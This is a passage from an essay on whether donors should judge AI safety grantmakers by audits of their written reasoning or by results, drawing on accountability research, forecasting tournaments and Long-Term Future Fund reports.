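These investors were scoring companies. An investor can have poor reasons for giving a company a high score it deserves, or reason well about a company that then disappoints. To test decision quality, researchers would have to grade how investors made each decision, using records from the time, and then compare the grades with returns.

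A cheaper method would be to ask managers to look back on past decisions and rate both the process and the result, but this can produce a correlation out of nothing. Suppose that half of a company's decisions succeeded, and that good reasoning had no effect on which ones. The Dutch medical supervisors graded the same reasoning about one point lower out of ten after a bad ending. If managers did the same, and their grades otherwise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the correlation between grades and success would be

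1 / √(1² + 4 × 1.5²) = 0.32.

This correlation is higher than most of the real ones for single forecasts and grants, and outcome bias alone would have produced it. The forecasting raters, the NIH reviewers and the Chicago investors all gave their scores before they knew the results, so their weaker correlations are better evidence.

### How much ten good grades prove

Suppose a donor thinks a grantmaker is equally likely to be good or ordinary, and reviewers give a high grade to 60% of a good grantmaker's decisions and 40% of an ordinary one's. A high grade is then 1.5 times as likely to come from a good grantmaker as from an ordinary one. The correlation between being a good grantmaker and getting a high grade is 0.2, about the same as between the language model's score for one explanation and the accuracy of one forecast.

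Each high grade raises the odds that the grantmaker is good by a factor of 1.5. If the grades are independent, a run of high grades soon becomes convincing evidence.

| High grades in a row | Odds that the grantmaker is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

Even a good grantmaker would get ten high grades in a row only about once in 165 attempts. Typically, six of the ten would be high and four low. Each low grade cancels one high grade, leaving two high grades, so the odds that the grantmaker is good are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 69%.

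Grades would still give the donor more evidence about a grantmaker than results would. With the hit rates of 5% and 10% used earlier, the better grantmaker would typically have two hits after twenty grants, which would raise the donor's probability that this is the better grantmaker from 50% to 60%. Twenty typical grades, twelve high and eight low, would raise it to 84%, and they would be available years sooner. This comparison assumes that the grades are independent and that a high grade is 1.5 times as likely from a good grantmaker, which the forecasting studies do not directly show.

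Grades of one person's work are unlikely to be independent. Someone who writes clearly may get high grades for good and bad decisions alike. The same reviewer may grade all ten records and share the grantmaker's opinions about AI. The decisions may also rest on the same premise, for example that AI companies will adopt outside safety tests, so a reviewer who finds it plausible in one record will find it plausible in all ten. If writing style completely determined the grades, the last nine would add no information to the first, and the probability would stay at 60%.

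Most cases will fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between two grades of the same person's work, beyond what the person's real ability explains, then n grades are worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.3, ten grades are worth about 2.7. Ten high grades in a row would then bring the probability to about 75% instead of 98%. Even a thousand would not take it past about 79%, because they can never be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent grades.

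A fund can reduce the overlap by giving each record to a different reviewer, which removes the effect of one reviewer's tastes but not of the writer's style. Findings from a premise check depend less on either. In the imaginary benchmark grant, whether another company had announced a rival on its website did not depend on how well manager A wrote.

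## What are the objections to judging grantmakers on their written reasons?

The forecasters and investors whose reasons or scores were associated with good results mostly had nothing to gain by impressing a reviewer. A grantmaker whose budget depends on audit grades would have a lot to gain, so critics can expect grantmakers to write for the grader. They can also expect audits to discourage bets that are hard to explain, miss mistakes that the reviewers share, expose applicants' private affairs, and give managers an excuse for failure.

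### Writing for the grader

Process accountability means having to justify how a decision was made, and outcome accountability means having to answer for its result. How people respond to either depends partly on what they know about the person they must answer to.

For *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were anonymous, while others expected to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant. The experimenters described this partner as liberal, as conservative or not at all. People who knew their partner's politics moved their stated views towards the partner's. Those who knew nothing about the partner thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.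 People who had to answer for a position they had already taken mostly looked for reasons they were right.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded from this research that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, according to the interview *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017). The helpful kind, he said, makes people answer, before they have committed themselves, to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know.

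A decision record can meet the last condition if managers write it while they are still deciding, but not if they write up a grant they have already promised. The condition about unknown views is harder to meet, because managers will know the rubric and can often guess who will apply it. The auditor could make guessing harder by drawing reviewers by lot after the managers have finished the record. People who think an audience has no right to influence them may assert their views more strongly or stop trying, so an auditor the managers don't respect could make their reasoning worse.

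Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, argue that laboratory studies overstate the benefits of process accountability. Participants in most of these experiments don't know what the evaluator considers good procedure, so they have to think broadly. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can simply follow it. When Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, had people learn to make predictions from uncertain clues, process accountability led them to stick too closely to the rules, while outcome accountability led them to stray too far from them.

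Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found that accountability sometimes improves accuracy, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes reduces it. According to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that process accountability left overall accuracy unchanged. It improved calibration in one of their experiments and helped people separate likely events from unlikely ones in the other, but it also made people more likely to use irrelevant information.

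In three studies, people who had to justify their process judged better than people who answered for results on tasks where each clue added separately to the total, but this advantage disappeared when the clues interacted (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*).

Hoffmann and colleagues' own experiments show the difference between the two tasks. Participants estimated how poisonous a drawn insect was, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as the length of its legs and the number of spots on its back. In the additive version, the answer was

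toxicity = 4a + 3b + 2c + d,

where each letter stands for one feature scored from 0 to 5. In the other version, the formula also multiplied some features together. Grants probably resemble the version with multiplication, because a brilliant researcher working on a useless problem achieves nothing.

Some participants occasionally had to explain an answer well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. On new insects, their average error was 6.2 points in the multiplied version, against 5.5 for people who never explained anything, and 6.2 against 5.8 in the additive version. Statistical tests favoured the hypothesis that explaining made no difference. Better explanations did not go with more accurate estimates either, and most participants mentioned only superficial features. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that process accountability looked good in earlier studies because they usually compared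 it with outcome accountability, which makes people's judgements worse.

*How to improve project funding decisions* (Van Rinsum, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 83 students played a manager at a clothing retailer. After a trial of longer opening hours, they decided how much of €100,000 to invest in continuing them, and a correct analysis gave €52,000. About 33% of the students whose evaluators graded their written reasoning chose the best amount, compared with 5% of those graded only on the amount. But the 5% comes from one of four groups averaging about 20 students, so it is roughly one person. The task also had a right answer, unlike a grant decision.

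Another group of students who were graded only on the amount were given a diagram linking on-time deliveries to customer satisfaction and then to income. About 30% of them found the best investment. A fund could draw a similar diagram for the imaginary benchmark grant, linking the benchmark's release to a company using it and then to a change in how the company trains its models. This would take minutes and require no auditor.

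The largest experiment favoured outcome accountability. In the 2014–15 season of the earlier IARPA tournament, psychologists gave 1,850 people the same training and randomly assigned them to groups judged on accuracy, on process or equally on both. Participants could forecast on up to 137 questions over ten months.

Half of the process score came from habits associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as making more forecasts on each question. For the other half, an average of about 11 other trained forecasters rated each written explanation without seeing the probabilities. The organisers told the process group that bad luck could not lower their scores.

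| Judged on | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are about twice as large as scores on the scale used earlier. The accuracy group's lead grew over the season. The gap between groups was smaller for individual forecasters than for the groups' averaged forecasts. Individual forecasters judged on both reasoning and accuracy were about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone.

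The last column is the clearest evidence for the worry that people will write for the grader. The process group's explanations changed more readers' minds, but readers who changed their forecasts improved them by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. A donor who picked the group with the most convincing explanations would have picked the least accurate of the three.

The comparison puts process audits at a disadvantage, because the accuracy group learned its scores about three times a month, whenever a question closed, and grantmakers rarely get such feedback. The psychologists who ran the experiment left open whether their result would hold with fewer chances to learn. They also could not rule out that better guidelines would have helped the process group.

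A fund can copy the group judged on both by grading the records and scoring the predictions in them. This would also be fairer to grantmakers who reason well but write badly or in a second language.

### Bets that are hard to put on paper

Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving rejects three demands that a process audit could easily bring back: strong evidence, expert agreement and a full written justification. Demanding strong evidence counts against new ideas, because nobody has had time to gather it. Ideas that experts agree on probably have other funders already, and requiring a full justification favours whatever is easiest to explain. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments may ignore completely or may adopt, with enormous effects. A manager could find it hard to justify such a proposal in writing, especially to a reviewer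 who has never worked in government.

Parikh raises a related concern about the whole field in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He doubts that a shortage of "evaluator hours" is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He thinks it matters more to notice important ideas that others underrate and act on them decisively. Grantmakers without deep knowledge of an area find it hard to back ideas that he calls "low status", and their past commitments to the community make it hard to change direction quickly.

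Auditing written reasons takes evaluators' time and may also commit grantmakers to their past positions. A manager who has published six careful rationales for funding one line of research will have those to defend when the seventh application arrives. Tetlock and colleagues' experiment suggests that such a manager would look for more reasons to continue funding it.

Sampling decisions also misses some of a grantmaker's work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, points out that grantmakers create grants as well as choosing among incoming proposals, for example by finding someone to found a new organisation. An auditor who samples a fund's grants and refusals will not see the organisations that nobody thought of starting.

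Some of these problems are smaller if grantmakers may include hunches in their written reasons. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), for example, Habryka explained why he recommended $220,000 for a researcher whose direction he had mostly thought unpromising. The researcher kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected, which suggested to him that he had been at least partly wrong about the direction. He thought it more important to reward work that changed his mind than work whose effects he could already predict.

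He was equally frank about a $100,000 grant for mathematical research that he had hardly studied. The research was so technical that he had found nobody who could explain it simply. He relied on other people's recommendations and the researcher's contributions to online discussions, and warned readers not to put much trust in his own predictions about the work. Neither rationale required strong evidence or expert consensus. Someone doing a premise check could still ask the people who recommended the researcher what they had said and how much of the work they had read.

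Neither rationale includes odds. Suppose Habryka had given the mathematical research a 5% chance of changing how other researchers approach the problem. Ignoring any other benefit, the grant would make sense only if that change were worth at least $2 million, and a reviewer could dispute that figure without understanding the mathematics. Recording the date of a hunch is useful too. If a manager calls a line of work underrated in 2026 and most of the field agrees by 2028, the manager deserves some credit for noticing early, and can get it long before anyone knows whether the work made AI safer.

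Reviewers may still give hunches low grades, and managers will learn not to act on them. A fund could reserve part of its budget, perhaps a tenth, for grants where managers record only a date, a probability, a sentence of explanation and any personal connection to the applicant. The auditor would check that the record was complete but not grade the argument. This would protect unusual bets, but it might benefit the managers' friends most.

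Hunches about people depend on whom the manager already knows. In an early discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one participant noticed that most of the independent researchers funded in two rounds had little or no online presence. He would have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting comments on the website LessWrong, and he thought this was because he knew the field mainly through public discussion. The managers may have known some of their grantees privately, but an applicant whom the evaluator knows neither privately nor from public writing can be judged only on the application form.

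Audits could further disadvantage applicants who have a good idea but a clumsy application and no referees. A manager who expects to be graded on written reasons has an incentive to prefer people whose merits are easy to write down, such as a high university mark or a reference from a well-known person. But funds that keep no records can favour connected applicants too, and nobody can check. If managers record how they know each applicant, an auditor can check whether strangers got as much of their time as acquaintances. The fund could also phone a random sample of the people it is about to refuse and count how often the call changes the decision. If it often does, the application form is testing how well people write.

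### Reviewers who share the fund's beliefs

Reviewers who share a fund's belief that AI companies will adopt outside safety tests won't fault a grant for relying on it. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same danger in intelligence agencies in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Since 2007, written standards have asked American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, state their uncertainty and consider alternatives. Colleagues who review their drafts can still miss an error because they all think alike, or because dogmatic superiors have intimidated them.

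AI safety has very few people to choose reviewers from. Hazell estimates that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. Their organisations are also connected. In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, and the fund's chair worked for Open Philanthropy. The fund later moved to become more independent, partly to get more diverse perspectives. Technical researchers outside the funds may hope to receive grants from them, which would give the researchers a reason not to annoy them. As described earlier, Giving What We Can reviewed a fund that it had proposed.

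Adding reviewers who share the fund's outlook won't help much. Suppose each has a 5% chance of questioning a false premise, while an outsider has a 40% chance. If three insiders judged independently, the chance of at least one questioning it would be 14% (1 − 0.95³), still well below the outsider's 40%. In practice, insiders would tend to overlook the same things, so their chance would be even lower.

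Outsiders are also flawed reviewers. Someone who thinks AI poses no serious danger will object to every grant, so their objections don't help a donor tell one fund from another. A specialist in charity management may not notice that a proposed experiment can't work. The auditor can get more from outsiders by giving them different jobs. A fact-checker with no ties to the field can test the premises about rivals, deadlines and other funders. Technical reviewers can judge whether the method could work. A well-informed sceptic can list the beliefs that the whole portfolio depends on, without grading the grants.

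Accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to reach a consensus. *Do the Right Thing* argues that staff who must justify themselves tend to defend the style of their own group. In an advertising agency, for example, research staff would favour numbers, while the creative department would favour empathy and personal judgment. A fund's technical and policy reviewers might divide in the same way, so it is probably better to publish their conclusions separately than to make them agree.

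Auditors should also state which assumptions their verdict depends on. An auditor might report that a fund reasons well if AI companies adopt outside tests, but that about half of its grants would be worth little if they don't. Donors who doubt that companies will adopt the tests could then choose another fund.

Inviting one outsider to object takes very little effort. Zhang and colleagues showed their account of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023–24 grants to other people before publishing it. A senior AI safety researcher strongly disputed a passage suggesting that independent researchers, some of them funded by the Long-Term Future Fund, had done work comparable to that of the AI company Anthropic. Zhang printed the objection and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. The dispute concerned results, but a fund could also invite outsiders to challenge its reasons before it makes a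 grant.

When reviewers all think alike, applicants whose ideas contradict the shared outlook have the most to lose, because a refusal will look well reasoned to everyone who reads it. An auditor who can afford only a few outside reviews should therefore use some of them to check refusals.

### Time and privacy

The funds' estimates of the time it takes to write forecasts for a grant range from minutes to many hours. The total also depends on how many people apply. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 90 applications a month in early 2023. At that rate, spending one hour writing about each application would take up more than half of a full-time job.

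Part of this burden would fall on applicants, who would wait longer for a reply. The median wait was 29 days. Someone with savings or a secure job can easily wait another fortnight, but a researcher whose salary is about to run out may have to give up the project.

The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications and 50% of those it didn't reject at first glance, so it rejected about a quarter at first glance. Writing full records for these rejections would waste time, but they are also the decisions in which a badly written application probably matters most. A reasonable compromise would be for the fund to explain most of them in one line and write full records for a few chosen at random.

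The time spent on records matters less when grants are large. Hazell expects AI safety grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. If there are still only 60 of them, each will be responsible for about $17 million a year, and a few days spent on records will be a tiny expense by comparison.

Privacy is a more serious problem. From January 2022 to April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million. Of the grantees, 52, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to publish any report about them. From May 2023 to March 2024, 13 grantees, who received $529,819, made the same request. Another 25, who received $790,251, agreed to a public report only if it did not identify them.

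Grantmakers sometimes withhold details that the public would need to check their reasoning. The fund gave $17,000 to an anonymous grantee studying whether new biotechnology could be misused. Zhang thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but was relying heavily on an academic and another outside researcher, and worried about possible harms. Zhang and the grantee both thought it better not to publish every detail, and an account complete enough for the public to audit might have been dangerous.

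Anonymity for grantees was meant for personal matters and for information that is dangerous to spread. Zhang has become slightly more sceptical of it, suspecting that some grantees simply find it a nuisance to have their funding made public. Zhang finds this understandable in each case but thinks it leaves everyone less well informed. At least one other manager disagreed.

A fund can keep a file from the public and still show it to an auditor. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it passed applications to other funders only where applicants had given permission. A fund could ask on its application form whether an independent auditor may read the file in confidence, and state that the answer won't affect the decision. The auditor should report how many applicants refused, since a fund could hide weak decisions among the refusals. Small donors, who now have to trust the fund, would have to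 trust the auditor instead.

Managers may write less candidly if they expect other people to read their notes. Some write frankly anyway, such as the Long-Term Future Fund manager who publicly mentioned his concerns about an organisation he was paying to hold a workshop. But Longview's notes on the people behind one grant contained nothing negative, even though outsiders would rarely see them. A fund could keep comments about an applicant's character in a separate file, let fewer people open it, and delete it after a fixed period.

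Written criticism can be fairer to applicants than gossip. If a referee's claim that someone abandoned an earlier project is written down, a checker can find out whether it is true, and the fund can ask the applicant. A remark in a private conversation can lose an applicant a grant without leaving a record to correct.

### Good reasons as an excuse

Process accountability can protect people who fail through their own fault as well as those who are unlucky. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe employees who explain a bad result by saying that they did everything "by the book". A grantmaker with excellent records could say much the same, and donors may worry that nobody will try hard enough unless failure has consequences.

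The Long-Term Future Fund's reports show how hard it can be to tell an excuse from a fair defence. In 2022 the fund paid $71,000 for six months' work on improving how the United States regulates prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Looking back, Zhang was unsure how happy to be with the result, but wrote, "I continue to believe it's a good grant ex-ante." That may well be right. One reason for the grant was that the regulators then in office seemed more sympathetic than usual, which a premise check could test. But Zhang's account gives no probability of success, so a reader can't tell whether the fund had expected a disappointing result.

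Probabilities make it possible to test a claim of bad luck over many grants. Suppose a manager gives each of 20 independent projects a 30% chance of reaching its main milestone. About six should succeed. If one or none does, the manager can't blame luck, because a result that poor would happen less than 1% of the time if the forecasts were right. The same test is nearly useless for hits, which are too rare for 20 grants to show much, so managers can keep blaming luck for years when they don't get one.

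More pressure for results would lead to a different kind of gaming. Tetlock and Mellers recall that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers manipulated the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which produced steady growth on paper but cost the company money. Grantmakers under similar pressure could fund projects that would have succeeded anyway, or describe failures as "almost right". They might also all back the same fashionable projects, as mutual fund managers do, in the belief that they can't all be fired.

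Counting results can protect people who disagree with their colleagues. Tetlock and Mellers point out that reviewers may give a dissenter poor marks for process because they find the conclusion unacceptable. If the dissenter's predictions later come true, a system that also counts results can make up for those marks. In a small field with a shared outlook, a grantmaker with unfashionable views may be safer having forecasts scored than being judged by a panel of reviewers.

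Banks combine the two approaches by limiting the risks traders may take and rewarding profits made within those limits. A trader who breaks the rules can be fired even if the trades make a lot of money. A fund could similarly require every grant to pass a basic check of its reasons, then give larger budgets to managers whose milestone forecasts prove accurate. People judged on two goals may concentrate on one and neglect the other, but in the forecasting tournament those judged on both did nearly as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

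Donors may also choose whichever standard suits their opinion of the fund. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe a 2013 study in which American managers tended to demand results from people they distrusted and accept good procedure from people they trusted. Liberals wanted strict outcome accountability for companies carrying out equal-opportunity rules, while conservatives wanted it for public school teachers. When they learned that teachers had altered test scores to meet a target, liberals mostly blamed the target and conservatives mostly blamed the teachers. The reactions reversed when company managers were the ones cheating.

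A fund's supporters will probably accept its reasons, while its critics ask to see results. Donors can guard against their own bias by writing down, before the fund's first report arrives, what they would count as failure and what they would do about it.
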